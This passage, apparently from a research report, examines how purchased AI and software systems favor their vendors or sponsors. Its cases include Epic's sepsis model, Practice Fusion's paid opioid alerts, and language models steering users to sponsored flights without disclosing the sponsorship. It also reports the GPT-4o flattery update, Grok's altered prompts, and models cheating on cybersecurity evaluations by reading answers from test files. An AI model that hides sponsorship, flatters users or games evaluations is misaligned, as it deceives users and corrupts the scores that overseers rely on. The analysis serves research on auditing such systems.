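Epic still runs the program. Becker's Hospital Review's *87 health systems named to Epic's 2026 Honor Roll, Gold Stars* reports grants of $755,000 to FMOL Health in Louisiana and $418,000 to Temple Health in Philadelphia. Temple Health has confirmed its grant. The criteria now have eight components, including patient experience, population health and staying current with Epic's latest features. These headings are too broad to show whether a sepsis model is still required.

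The payments gave hospitals a reason to adopt the model regardless of its accuracy. They also make Epic's adoption figures a poor guide to the model's quality, a concern that Glenn Cohen, a Harvard health law expert, raised with STAT. But they are not evidence that Epic designed the model to benefit itself, since a hospital could receive the same payment whether the model's alerts were right or wrong.

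### Version 2

In 2022, STAT obtained internal documents showing that Epic was changing how it defined the onset of sepsis and was advising hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* called the advice a major shift. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who saw the advice as a retreat from the claim that hospitals could use the model out of the box. That reading is a little unfair, since Epic had said in 2021 that its models needed tuning, although retraining changes the model's weights and tuning version 1 did not.

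Version 2 uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees that each correct errors left by the ones before. Epic developed it with Sepsis-3, a widely used clinical definition that requires signs that doctors suspect an infection (a culture and antibiotics) and a marked worsening of organ function. Epic recommends retraining the model on at least 35,000 of a hospital's own patient encounters, according to Patel and colleagues.

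Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. They compared the systems using the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
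| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Sensitivity if those cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

This time, the hospital results were close to Epic's own figures. Epic employees told the researchers that the AUROC had been between 0.83 and 0.86 in the company's tests at three sites. Dutta and colleagues give Epic's range as 0.84 to 0.88. Only Michigan's result was below either range, and the difference was small.

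Version 1 ran silently at all four systems, which allowed a fair comparison on the same patients. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%, and version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. However, staff could see version 2's alerts, and an alert might have led a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that made the patient count as a sepsis case. This would make version 2 look more accurate than it was. Sepsis rates did not rise after the switch, so this effect was probably small.

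Comparing version 2's results with those of the earlier Michigan study would exaggerate the improvement. That study covered only patients admitted to the hospital, while the newer ones include people who visited the emergency department and went home. Few of those people have sepsis, and the model can easily rank them below patients who do. At Mass General Brigham, where Dutta and colleagues tested version 2, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that did not lead to admission. The AUROC was 0.89 for all encounters but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department.

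The last two rows of the table concern patients for whom the model offers no usable warning. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis during that hour without a blood count, who made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to 42%. Some may have been obviously ill enough on arrival to need no alert, but a hospital that reads only the headline figure would expect more warnings than it will get.

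The suitable threshold also varied widely between hospitals. Tuttle and colleagues, who tested version 2 at Tufts Medicine near Boston, report that Epic recommended starting with a score of 25. At Michigan, that setting would catch fewer than 60% of cases, because the hospital had to lower the threshold to 14 to catch 60%. At Emory, it would catch more than 60% but cause more false alarms than a setting of 37. A hospital that keeps the suggested score without testing the model could therefore miss too many cases or get too many false alarms. Low in-house expertise can thus change how a purchased system behaves, but the change does not consistently favor the vendor.

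### The remaining problem of definitions

Even after Epic chose a clinical definition of sepsis, the model's results depended on the definition used to test it, and a vendor could honestly advertise any of them. Mass General Brigham trained version 2 on Sepsis-3, but the model's AUROC was highest (0.94) for the definition that the US government uses to judge hospitals' sepsis care and lowest (0.85) for the CDC's surveillance definition. The PPV was highest for Sepsis-3 at every threshold, partly because more patients met that definition.

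Sepsis-3 also depends on what doctors do. A patient whose infection nobody suspects gets no culture and no antibiotics, and so never counts as a case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their study leaves out such patients, who would benefit most from a warning. A test against Sepsis-3 can show that the model flags patients before doctors suspect an infection, but not that it flags patients whose infections doctors miss.

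Version 2 seems to anticipate them better than version 1. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactic acid test, the AUROC fell by about 0.02 at most sites, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found no fall for Sepsis-3 when they excluded scores after the orders for cultures and antibiotics, but that result is weak evidence because they had already dated the onset of sepsis to the culture or antibiotics. When they excluded scores after the first lactic acid order, the AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75. Version 2 still includes medications among its inputs.

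False alarms remain common. At Tufts, where the hospitals had not retrained the model, Tuttle and colleagues obtained their AUROC of 0.86 by judging each hospitalization by its highest relevant score. When they tested at regular intervals whether the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do to spare their staff, reduced the AUROC to 0.53, because an early false alert could suppress a later correct one.

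Using a similar method, Wong and colleagues found a higher AUROC, 0.75 to 0.85, for predicting sepsis in the next 12 hours. Their hospitals had retrained the model, but Wong and colleagues also calculated the AUROC differently, so the gap does not measure the benefit of retraining. Even with the retrained model, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours.

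### Which kind of failure this was

Vendor convenience seems to best explain version 1's design. Billing codes were already in the records, and one set of weights for all customers was cheaper than a separate model for each. The errors also fit this explanation. The model did well against diagnosis codes, worse against clinical definitions, and worst on predictions made before treatment, as expected when a label records what doctors did rather than whether the patient had the disease.

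In Epic's defense, its training data ended in 2015, and experts did not publish the Sepsis-3 definition until 2016. Epic could still have relabeled the data before the 2018 release.

The label cannot explain the whole gap, because version 1 reached an AUROC of 0.84 at one of the four systems even when the researchers used Sepsis-3. The model was also inaccurate at some hospitals. Epic trained it on data from three health systems, and it did not transfer well to some others. Epic's model for missed appointments also suggests that labels are not the only problem. A missed appointment is easy to record correctly, yet Patel and colleagues found that the model had an average AUROC of 0.62 in outside tests, against the 0.77 that Epic reported. Epic's model for patients whose condition is getting worse did about as well as Epic had said, at 0.79 against 0.80.

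Nothing in these studies suggests that Epic deliberately biased the model in its own favor. Epic did not charge for the model and earned no money from missed cases or false alarms. It had a commercial interest in getting hospitals to use its software, which could explain the Honor Roll payments and perhaps the release of one model for all hospitals, but not which patients received alerts.

The false alarms in version 2 have a different cause. Sepsis is rare and hard to predict, and Wong and colleagues note that all sepsis models produce many false alarms. A more expert buyer could choose a better alert threshold or a better response to alerts, but could not eliminate the false alarms.

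### Whether testing led to the redesign

The timing suggests that outside testing contributed to the redesign. The Michigan study and STAT's first investigation appeared in the summer of 2021, and Epic released version 2 about 16 months later. The new version addressed two of the main criticisms, the label and the lack of local training. Patient Safety Learning's *Epic's overhaul of a flawed algorithm* (2022) describes Epic as having been forced to rewrite the algorithm.

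Outside tests probably influenced what Epic changed in version 2 and how soon, but the evidence does not show that they forced the change. Nobody can say what version 2 would have looked like without them. Epic has not publicly credited the Michigan study with the change. It has also released second versions of several other models that hospitals can train on their own data, which suggests a broader plan that it might have carried out anyway. Bad publicity and customer complaints could have mattered as much as the measurements.

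If the tests did contribute, a few expert hospitals improved a product that all of Epic's customers could use, as the theory about shared products predicts. But the improvement took years and has reached only some customers. In August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used version 2, while more than 100 organizations still used version 1. The Houston hospitals studied by Ostermayer and colleagues had switched on version 1 in December 2022, a month after version 2 came out and 18 months after the Michigan study.

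Nobody has published a breakdown of which organizations still use version 1 or why. Retraining requires a data team and tens of thousands of encounters, so smaller hospitals may have put off the change. They might benefit from the newer version without retraining it, since its AUROC was within Epic's reported range when Tufts tested it that way. But Wong and colleagues could not test the model without retraining, because all four of their health systems had already retrained it. A hospital without a data team therefore has to judge the model's likely performance from one study of three hospitals around Boston.

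## Cases and tests in which a tool favored its vendor or a sponsor

Epic earned nothing when its sepsis alerts were wrong, but Practice Fusion, another maker of health record software, took money from a drug company to show doctors alerts meant to increase opioid prescriptions. The case is unusually well documented because Practice Fusion admitted the facts in a 2020 settlement with US prosecutors. The alerts followed fixed rules rather than coming from a trained model, but they reached doctors in the same way as an AI warning.

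### Practice Fusion

Practice Fusion gave its software to medical practices for free, and drug companies paid it to create alerts. In 2013 it began pitching such alerts to a manufacturer of extended-release opioids, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020). These drugs are more dangerous than immediate-release opioids and were more profitable for the manufacturer. The court papers call the manufacturer Pharma Co. X, and Brouwer, in *Criminal Conspiracy Alleged By Vermont Prosecutors Involved Purdue Pharma*, identified it as Purdue.

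The drug company worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses as the dangers of opioids became better known. In March 2015, Practice Fusion proposed an alert built around the drug company's sales goals, which included reaching patients who had never taken opioids. A Practice Fusion employee estimated that the alert would bring in 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue. The employee told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person. Under the 2016 contract, the drug company paid $815,100 for the alert and $144,600 for a study of past data. The same contract stated that the project would follow national guidelines and not encourage use of the drug company's products.

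The sponsor's marketing staff helped edit the alert. At their request, a Practice Fusion sales manager added extended-release opioids to the draft as a treatment option. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience prescribing these drugs, approved the change.

The finished program had three alerts. The first asked the doctor to record a pain score. The second suggested a detailed pain questionnaire for patients with chronic pain or repeated scores of 4 or more out of 10. The third asked for a treatment plan and offered a menu of nine entries, including physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery and opioids, with extended-release opioids named in parentheses. The menu presented all the options as equals. CDC guidelines published in March 2016 advised doctors to prefer non-opioid treatment for chronic pain and to start with immediate-release opioids if they prescribed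 any. Staff at both companies read the guidelines while designing the alerts and left the advice out.

The alerts appeared about 230 million times between July 2016 and the spring of 2019. In a December 2016 presentation, more than two years before the program ended, Practice Fusion told the sponsor that prescriptions were shifting toward extended-release opioids. The presentation also showed that pain had fallen in only 39% of patients taking them, the lowest share for any treatment it compared.

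The evidence that the alerts were meant to increase prescribing of extended-release opioids is much stronger than the evidence that they did. Doctors who received the alerts prescribed these opioids at a higher rate than doctors who did not. But the alerts appeared for patients in pain, so the doctors who saw them probably treated more patients in pain to begin with. The shift in prescribing that Practice Fusion reported to its sponsor had no comparison group.

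The *Statement of Facts* does not explain why clinics failed to notice the sponsorship, but it describes details that would have hidden it: the alerts named no brand, the menu listed real treatments, and the payment appeared only in a contract between the two companies. A practice that adopts free software may also skip the questions it would ask before a purchase, as some cities do. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Practice Fusion did not disclose the scheme even after receiving a formal demand for documents about the drug company. Courthouse News reports that investigators in the U.S. attorney's office in Vermont discovered the case themselves.

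A clinic with more expertise could have protected its patients without knowing about the payment. A pain specialist could have checked the CDC guidelines and seen that the menu offered extended-release opioids too freely. A large practice could have compared its prescriptions before and after July 2016. Either comparison could have given a clinic good reason to ignore the alert, but proving favoritism required the emails and the contract.

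Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million. The civil part of the settlement also covered 13 other alert deals with drug companies, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Practice Fusion to pay $145M settlement, resolves kickback allegations*. Selling alerts like the opioid one was therefore a line of business for the company. Prosecutors later accused it of violating the 2020 agreement, and the two sides have since resolved that dispute, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations*.

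### A harmful label without a sponsor

The health-risk tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019 understated Black patients' needs only because it predicted costs instead of illness. The tool did not use race as an input, and nobody paid to have the error introduced.

The vendor reacted very differently from Practice Fusion. When the researchers reported the problem, the vendor repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same risk scores. The researchers and the vendor then tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. A vendor that profited from the disparity would have had a reason to resist, but this cooperation doesn't prove that the vendor had gained nothing from the cost label.

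The vendor did benefit from convenience, since insurance claims already record costs. Any health system with the scores and its patients' medical records could have checked whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally sick. That check requires a competent analyst but no access to the vendor's secrets, so expertise would have helped more here than at a Practice Fusion clinic. But someone also has to think of checking, and large health systems with research staff used such tools for years before anyone published the comparison.

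### Language models and their makers' products

A language model can favor its maker by praising the maker's products or by choosing them when it does a task. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models for such praise as part of a wider study of manipulative behavior, which used 660 prompts in six categories. The prompts on brand bias asked about the quality of chatbots or asked for comparisons between AI companies. Three language models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, then judged whether the answers made the chatbot's own maker or products look better. On average, 29% of the answers did, with rates ranging from 1% for Mistral 7B to 64% for GPT-4.

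The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke the behavior, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. An accurate statement that the maker's model was the best available could also count as bias. The judges matched human reviewers on 79% to 88% of the brand-bias labels, but much of that agreement could arise by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.44 to 0.49. Kran and colleagues conclude that some models are "explicitly designed" to favor their developers' products, but their evidence does not establish this, because a model trained on text that praises ChatGPT could give the same answers without anyone planning it.

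Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, tested a possible cause by changing what a model was told about its identity. They gave models the names of two chatbots and asked them to put one name beside each word in a list of positive and negative words. On ChatGPT's website, GPT-4o favored GPT over Gemini on 98% of the words. The preference disappeared when the researchers used the API, which developers use to build their own products. It returned, at 94%, when they added one line to the system prompt telling the model it was ChatGPT. When the line said the model was Gemini, it favored Gemini almost every time.

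*The Quiet Bundling* tested something closer to purchase advice than matching words. It gave coding agents, which write software on a developer's instructions, 25 programming tasks that each required a connection to some company's AI model. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, chose Anthropic's software kit more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's agent, Codex, chose OpenAI's nearly every time. When the researchers added invented test results that made the rival's kit look better, Codex mostly switched, but Claude Code did not.

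The same Claude model behaved very differently outside Anthropic's product. The table combines these results with those for GPT-4o.

| Behavior measured | In the maker's product | Same model through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chooses Anthropic's kit, with no options suggested | over 80% | 22% |
| Claude chooses Anthropic's kit although the prompt says OpenAI's is better | 88% | 16% |
| Claude appoints itself as judge of other models although the prompt recommends a rival | 92% | 7% |
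| GPT-4o favors GPT over Gemini in the word test | 98% | 53% (chance is 50%) |

Claude Code comes with a list of built-in skills, one of which covers Anthropic's API. The entry doesn't tell the model to prefer Anthropic, but in one logged chain of reasoning the model cited the entry as a reason for choosing Anthropic over OpenAI. A feature the vendor added for convenience can thus steer business to the vendor. Many customers may not mind, since people who pay for Anthropic's agent may already have an account for its API. But when the agents graded code samples that researchers had randomly labeled as the work of Claude, Codex or a human, neither gave meaningfully higher marks to samples labeled as its own company's.

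The vendor earns API fees from these choices, which are easy to see in the finished code. Any developer who reads it can see whose model it calls and ask for a different one. Someone who can't read code probably won't look. This is one of the clearest ways expertise could protect a buyer, although the experiment did not compare expert and inexpert developers.

Coding agents can also be more likely than their competitors to choose tools that their own makers have bought. In *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, Ong (2026) gave Codex and Claude Code the same 60 open-ended prompts in five software projects and repeated the test three times. OpenAI, the maker of Codex, owns Statsig, which lets developers switch features on for selected users. Codex made Statsig its first choice in 27% of the relevant answers, and Claude Code never did. Anthropic, the maker of Claude Code, owns Bun,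 which runs JavaScript programs. Claude Code put Bun first in 63% of answers and Codex in 13%, though each agent gave only 30 answers on that subject.

Ong warns that these gaps do not show motive, because a model may have been trained on more documentation for one tool than another. Models also have strong brand preferences where no ownership is apparent. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek each recommended its top brand in 70% to 76% of answers, averaged across many product categories. In telecommunications, GPT recommended T-Mobile most often, while the other two most often recommended Verizon. A better test of ownership would compare a maker's models from before and after it bought the tool, using rival models to account for changes in the tool's popularity.

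### Paid recommendations

The flight-booking experiment by Wu and colleagues avoids this problem because the researchers chose the sponsors at random. But the instruction to favor sponsors came from the booking site that runs the assistant, so the conflict is between the deployer and its users. A vendor that writes a finished product's system prompt could use the same method against the deployer.

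In a second test by Wu and colleagues, the user asked to book an airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 still brought up a sponsored alternative in 88% of trials. The researchers found no false statements about the flights from any of the models, so checking the assistant's facts would not have exposed the bias. But when the models mentioned a sponsored flight, they did not disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing models to serve ads lowered their scores on certain benchmarks by only about 2%, so general ability tests may miss advertising too.

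In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight test on ten open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and two OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. The averages depend heavily on how researchers classify the answers. Classifying the same 1,000 replies with three judge models gave rates of 47%, 65% and 71%.

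The size of the commission had little effect on how often GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight. Raising it from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most seven percentage points, while raising the user's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by about 80 points. The model followed a general suggestion to favor sponsors and adjusted for what the customer could afford, but it did not maximize the site's earnings.

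Maier and colleagues also tested whether users could protect themselves by adding a short sentence to their request.

| What the user added | Sponsored picks, ten open-weight models | Sponsored picks, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favor sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
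| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The last two requests tell the model to choose by price, so their success isn't surprising. The request to ignore sponsors worked almost as well without mentioning price, but a user has to suspect sponsorship to think of making it. Correcting the bias with a request is easier for flights than for most things a hospital or city buys, because the two flights differed mainly in price. A doctor choosing among treatments cannot ask for the cheapest acceptable one and expect the bias to disappear.

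Deployers may find it harder than users do to correct a model. In the test by Maier and colleagues, adding a system instruction to serve only the customer reduced GPT-4o's sponsored picks from 45% to 26%. But when Wu and colleagues gave a similar instruction to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, the models usually recommended sponsored flights more often than without it, in many cases over 90% of the time. A deployer with the expertise to write a protective instruction therefore also needs to test whether it works.

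The choice of model can matter more than the instruction. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues told models to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, when doing so was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the lenders to a user in financial trouble in at most 1% of trials, while every other model tested did so in more than 60%. A deployer that ran this test before buying could have avoided the problem without the vendor's help.

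Testing a live product is harder because the tester can't assign its sponsors. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, audited 1,536 answers to real shopping questions. When ChatGPT recommended products, it stated a personal preference in 79% of answers, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's AI Overviews. The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a question, so a tester who asks only once could mistake random variation for favoritism, or miss real favoritism. The audit doesn't show whether payments affect which products the chatbots recommend.

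### Changes made by the vendor after release

A vendor can quickly change a hosted chatbot for all its users. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model excessively flattering, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

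The ratings were a proxy label that OpenAI could collect easily, but users tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI could have gained in the short run if flattered users came back more often. But the quick withdrawal and the damage to its reputation suggest that OpenAI more likely used the ratings for convenience than to exploit users.

Before release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and a trial with a small group of users suggested that they liked the new version. None of the tests specifically measured flattery. A deployer could have noticed the change by asking the model a fixed set of questions every day, including some in which the user is wrong. It could also have reduced its exposure by building on a dated version of the model through the API, which OpenAI does not replace with each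 ChatGPT update. Both steps require some technical skill, and a small office that only subscribes to ChatGPT is unlikely to take either.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had several similar incidents in 2025 with its chatbot Grok. The one that most clearly served the vendor's side came in February. Users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added it without approval and that the company had removed it. If so, the company did not plan the change, but its owner still stood to benefit while it lasted.

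In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X, Musk's social network. xAI said someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to require review before employees could change them.

In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update, active for 16 hours, that had restored old instructions telling Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and keep its replies engaging. This led it to repeat extremist views. xAI said the fault was separate from the underlying language model, so companies using the model without those instructions were presumably unaffected. The instructions may have been meant to increase engagement on X, but the resulting posts embarrassed xAI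 rather than benefiting it.

That same month, xAI acknowledged that its new model, Grok 4, sometimes responded to requests for its opinion by searching for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject, to align its answer with the company's views. xAI described this as a fault and changed the prompt. The behavior resembles the results of Lehr and colleagues, in that a model that can identify its maker may favor it without being instructed to.

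Ordinary users discovered most of these problems because Grok replies in public and its errors were extreme. An expert deployer could now compare the published prompts from week to week. In February, that deployer would have had to get the chatbot to reveal its prompt, as some users did, or notice that Grok was leaving out certain sources. A deployer with no expertise could have noticed the July posts but probably not the missing sources. A contract requiring the vendor to announce changes would help in both cases, but only if the vendor knows about them. xAI said employees had made two of these changes without approval.

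### Why the known cases do not give a rate

Nobody knows how many purchased systems favor their vendors or sponsors. The Practice Fusion scheme came to light because prosecutors obtained the company's internal emails, and according to Courthouse News, the case was the first criminal one against a vendor of electronic health records. That could mean such schemes are rare, or that investigators seldom look for them. The GPT-4o and Grok problems were obvious to millions of people, but a hospital tool that slightly favors one supplier's products would not attract that kind of attention.

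Counting known cases could make expert deployers seem more likely to have biased systems than inexpert ones, even when they are less likely to. Suppose 100 expert deployers have 5 biased systems among them and discover 4, while 100 inexpert deployers have 20 and discover 2. The public record would then contain twice as many cases from the experts, although the inexpert deployers had four times as many biased systems.

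Controlled tests do not show how often products on the market are biased. The percentages they report are shares of prompts that researchers wrote, often with a sponsor the researchers also invented. To estimate the rate among real products, auditors would need to draw a random sample of products in use, read their system prompts and sponsorship contracts, and test each product in the form its customers receive.

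## How vendors report their own performance

Few buyers can read a product's system prompt or its maker's sponsorship contracts, so most depend on what the vendor tells them. A self-reported result is a performance figure that a vendor produces and publishes about its own system. Such a figure can be accurate and still mislead a buyer, and many vendors publish none.

### What vendors tell local governments

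The GovAI Coalition's disclosure form, the AI FactSheet, has 23 open-ended questions for vendors about what a system does, what data trained it, how well it performs and how the vendor oversees it. Hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public bodies use the form. Completing it is voluntary, unlike the disclosures some purchasing rules require, but vendors generally have to do so to join the coalition. The coalition mainly checks the forms for completeness rather than accuracy.

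*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) scored 39 completed forms with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. A score of 1 means little or no relevant information, and a score of 3 means substantive disclosure. Vendors did best at explaining what their product is for, with 16 forms scoring 3. On training data, 22 forms scored 1 and 10 scored 2. One vendor said it had used "tens of thousands of images," without saying what they showed.

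Vendors gave no performance results in 21 of the 39 forms, although 18 of those 21 mentioned some measure of performance. Vendors that did give numbers often left out the information needed to interpret them. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the questions. No vendor reported a test on a public dataset.

When asked about performance, some vendors cited business benefits, such as a 70% to 90% cut in report-writing time. A city may well care about saving time, but that figure doesn't measure how many mistakes the reports contain.

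The scores measure how much a vendor disclosed, not whether its answers were true or its product was good. The sample may also make the industry look more open than it is, since vendors that deal with a coalition devoted to governing AI are probably more open than most.

Disclosure has not spread among vendors through these forms, even though the forms ask for results directly. This counts against the argument that good sellers will publish their results and shame the others into following. One likely reason is that buyers do not treat missing results as a bad sign. A city finance specialist told Kuehnert and colleagues that they wanted to know how a product solves the problem and did not care about the programming. A buyer who can't tell a good accuracy figure from a poor one has little reason to penalize a vendor for leaving it out.

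### Why vendors say so little

Kuehnert and colleagues also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Vendors often saw the FactSheet as marketing, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. The coalition keeps a searchable registry of completed FactSheets, so one may be the first thing a potential customer reads about a product.

Vendors also feared public records laws, which can require a government to release what companies write to it. Small firms without legal staff worried most that competitors would read their answers. This is a good reason to keep prompts and methods secret but a weaker one to withhold error rates, because a rival can't copy a product from its accuracy score, though it could use a low score in a sales pitch.

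Other vendors could not answer. Many build their product on a language model from another company, which has not told them what data it used. This explains some of the missing information about training data but not the missing performance results, because a vendor can test its finished product without knowing how someone else trained the model inside it.

Better answers from vendors would not help agencies that lack the expertise to interpret them. Agencies often look for certifications instead, such as SOC 2 or ISO standards. These give some assurance about how a company is run, but no comparable certifications exist for bias or model behavior.

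Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the forms are still useful for starting a conversation. For example, one vendor wrote that it managed bias through mandatory human review, so a city could then ask what the reviewers do. A city privacy specialist said that one vendor had answered as well as it could because it trusted the city not to treat the form as a trap. The researchers advise the coalition not to base its quality certification on the forms alone, and they expect that cities will also need audits, pilots or other tests.

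The argument is plausible, but it rests on interviews and on the researchers' experience as volunteers in the coalition. They did not compare purchases made with and without the form. Someone also has to notice that a vendor's first answer is vague before asking a follow-up question, so the form probably helps most in cities that already have some expertise.

### How an accurate score can mislead

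Companies that build language models publish far more numbers than the typical FactSheet vendor. Most of these numbers come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A developer can report every score correctly and still lead buyers to overestimate its model.

A vendor can make its model look better by choosing which tests to report. A model that leads on six benchmarks out of ten looks like a clear winner if the vendor publishes only those six. Outsiders usually can't see what was left out. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) compares evaluations by developers and outsiders. Its interview plan was to show developers the evaluations in their latest published report and ask whether they had run others.

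Test conditions also affect the score. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 40% of the time. If the developer gives it five attempts and can reliably pick out a correct one, the model fails only when all five attempts fail. If the attempts are independent, the chance of that is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so the score rises to 92%. In practice, attempts at the same problem tend to fail together, so the gain is smaller. A buyer who pays for one attempt per problem still gets a 40% success rate.

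Developers often disclose the conditions behind their benchmark results, but a buyer has to find and understand them. The show notes for *What I learned from cheating clankers* (Wilson, 2026), a podcast episode on benchmark gaming, link to several examples, including Anthropic's use of parallel attempts with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's single-model and "Ultra" configurations of GPT-5.6.

Contamination is harder for developers to disclose because they may not know about it. Benchmark questions circulate online, and a model trained on them may have memorized the answers. AI agents can also find answers during the test by browsing the web or opening files, which NIST, the US measurement agency, calls "solution contamination."

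*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how much cheating can inflate a score. The study gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited the logs of 1,518 runs. Without any instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly. In the other successful runs, they found published solutions online or read the answer from the test's own files. Strict instructions reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

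Kouremetis points out that Anthropic reported near-perfect scores for Claude Opus 4.6 on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, without an audit for cheating. A buyer who read the score could not have known how much of it, if any, came from cheating. The missing audit doesn't prove that the score was inflated, since models cheat less when a test gives them fewer opportunities.

Britain's AI Security Institute has the same problem with its own tests. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The AI news site The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in about 14% of runs (*Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*).

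When a model cheats on an evaluation and nobody detects it, the vendor's score rises, so the error favors the vendor even if nobody at the company intended it. The vendor also has little commercial reason to look for cheating, because reading thousands of logs costs money and can only lower the score.

### Publishing only the best variant

A developer often finishes with several versions of a model that are about equally good. If it tests them all and publishes only the highest score, that score will usually overstate how good the model is, because it was probably due in part to luck.

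Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good variants on a leaderboard where chance moves each score by about 10 points in either direction (a standard deviation of 10). Each variant has a 3.6% chance of scoring more than 18 points too high, so the chance that none of them does is 0.964^20, or about 48%. The best score is therefore slightly more likely than not to be more than 18 points too high. On average, it is about 19 points too high, even though every vote was real and the developer changed nothing.

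| Equally good variants tested | Average excess in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 20 | 19 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

The first few extra variants account for most of the inflation in the best score. The inflation is also proportional to the noise, so with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 20 scores would be only about 9 points too high.

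New votes reduce the error. If the winning variant receives as many new votes as it had before, and the leaderboard averages old and new votes together, the excess falls from 19 points to about 9. With nine times as many new votes as old ones, it falls to about 2. A score in a launch announcement stays the same unless the developer updates it.

The table assumes that each variant's luck is independent. But variants of one model tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so they share much of their luck on a fixed benchmark. In the scenarios in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) estimated that a model picked from 27 related variants needed the same lead to be convincing as one picked from 5 to 19 unrelated ones. They measured a correlation of 0.46 between the variants' scores in one family of models. With that correlation, the score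 of the best of 20 variants in the example above would be about 14 points too high.

The calculation matters only if the published gap is meaningful, and many gaps are not. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighboring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. In 391 of them, the higher model's lead was too small to rule out chance, even assuming its developer had tested only one variant. A buyer choosing between neighbors on such a list can reasonably ignore the ranking and compare prices.

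Nobody outside a company knows how many variants it tried, so Yang and Chen calculated how many each lead could withstand. The few larger leads differed in how well they held up under the correction. The third-ranked model's lead was no longer convincing if its developer had tried three or more variants. A lead on a newer version of the leaderboard survived every adjustment they reported.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

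Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a leaderboard of AI models based on public votes. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A statistical method then converts the votes into ratings that account for the strength of each model's opponents.

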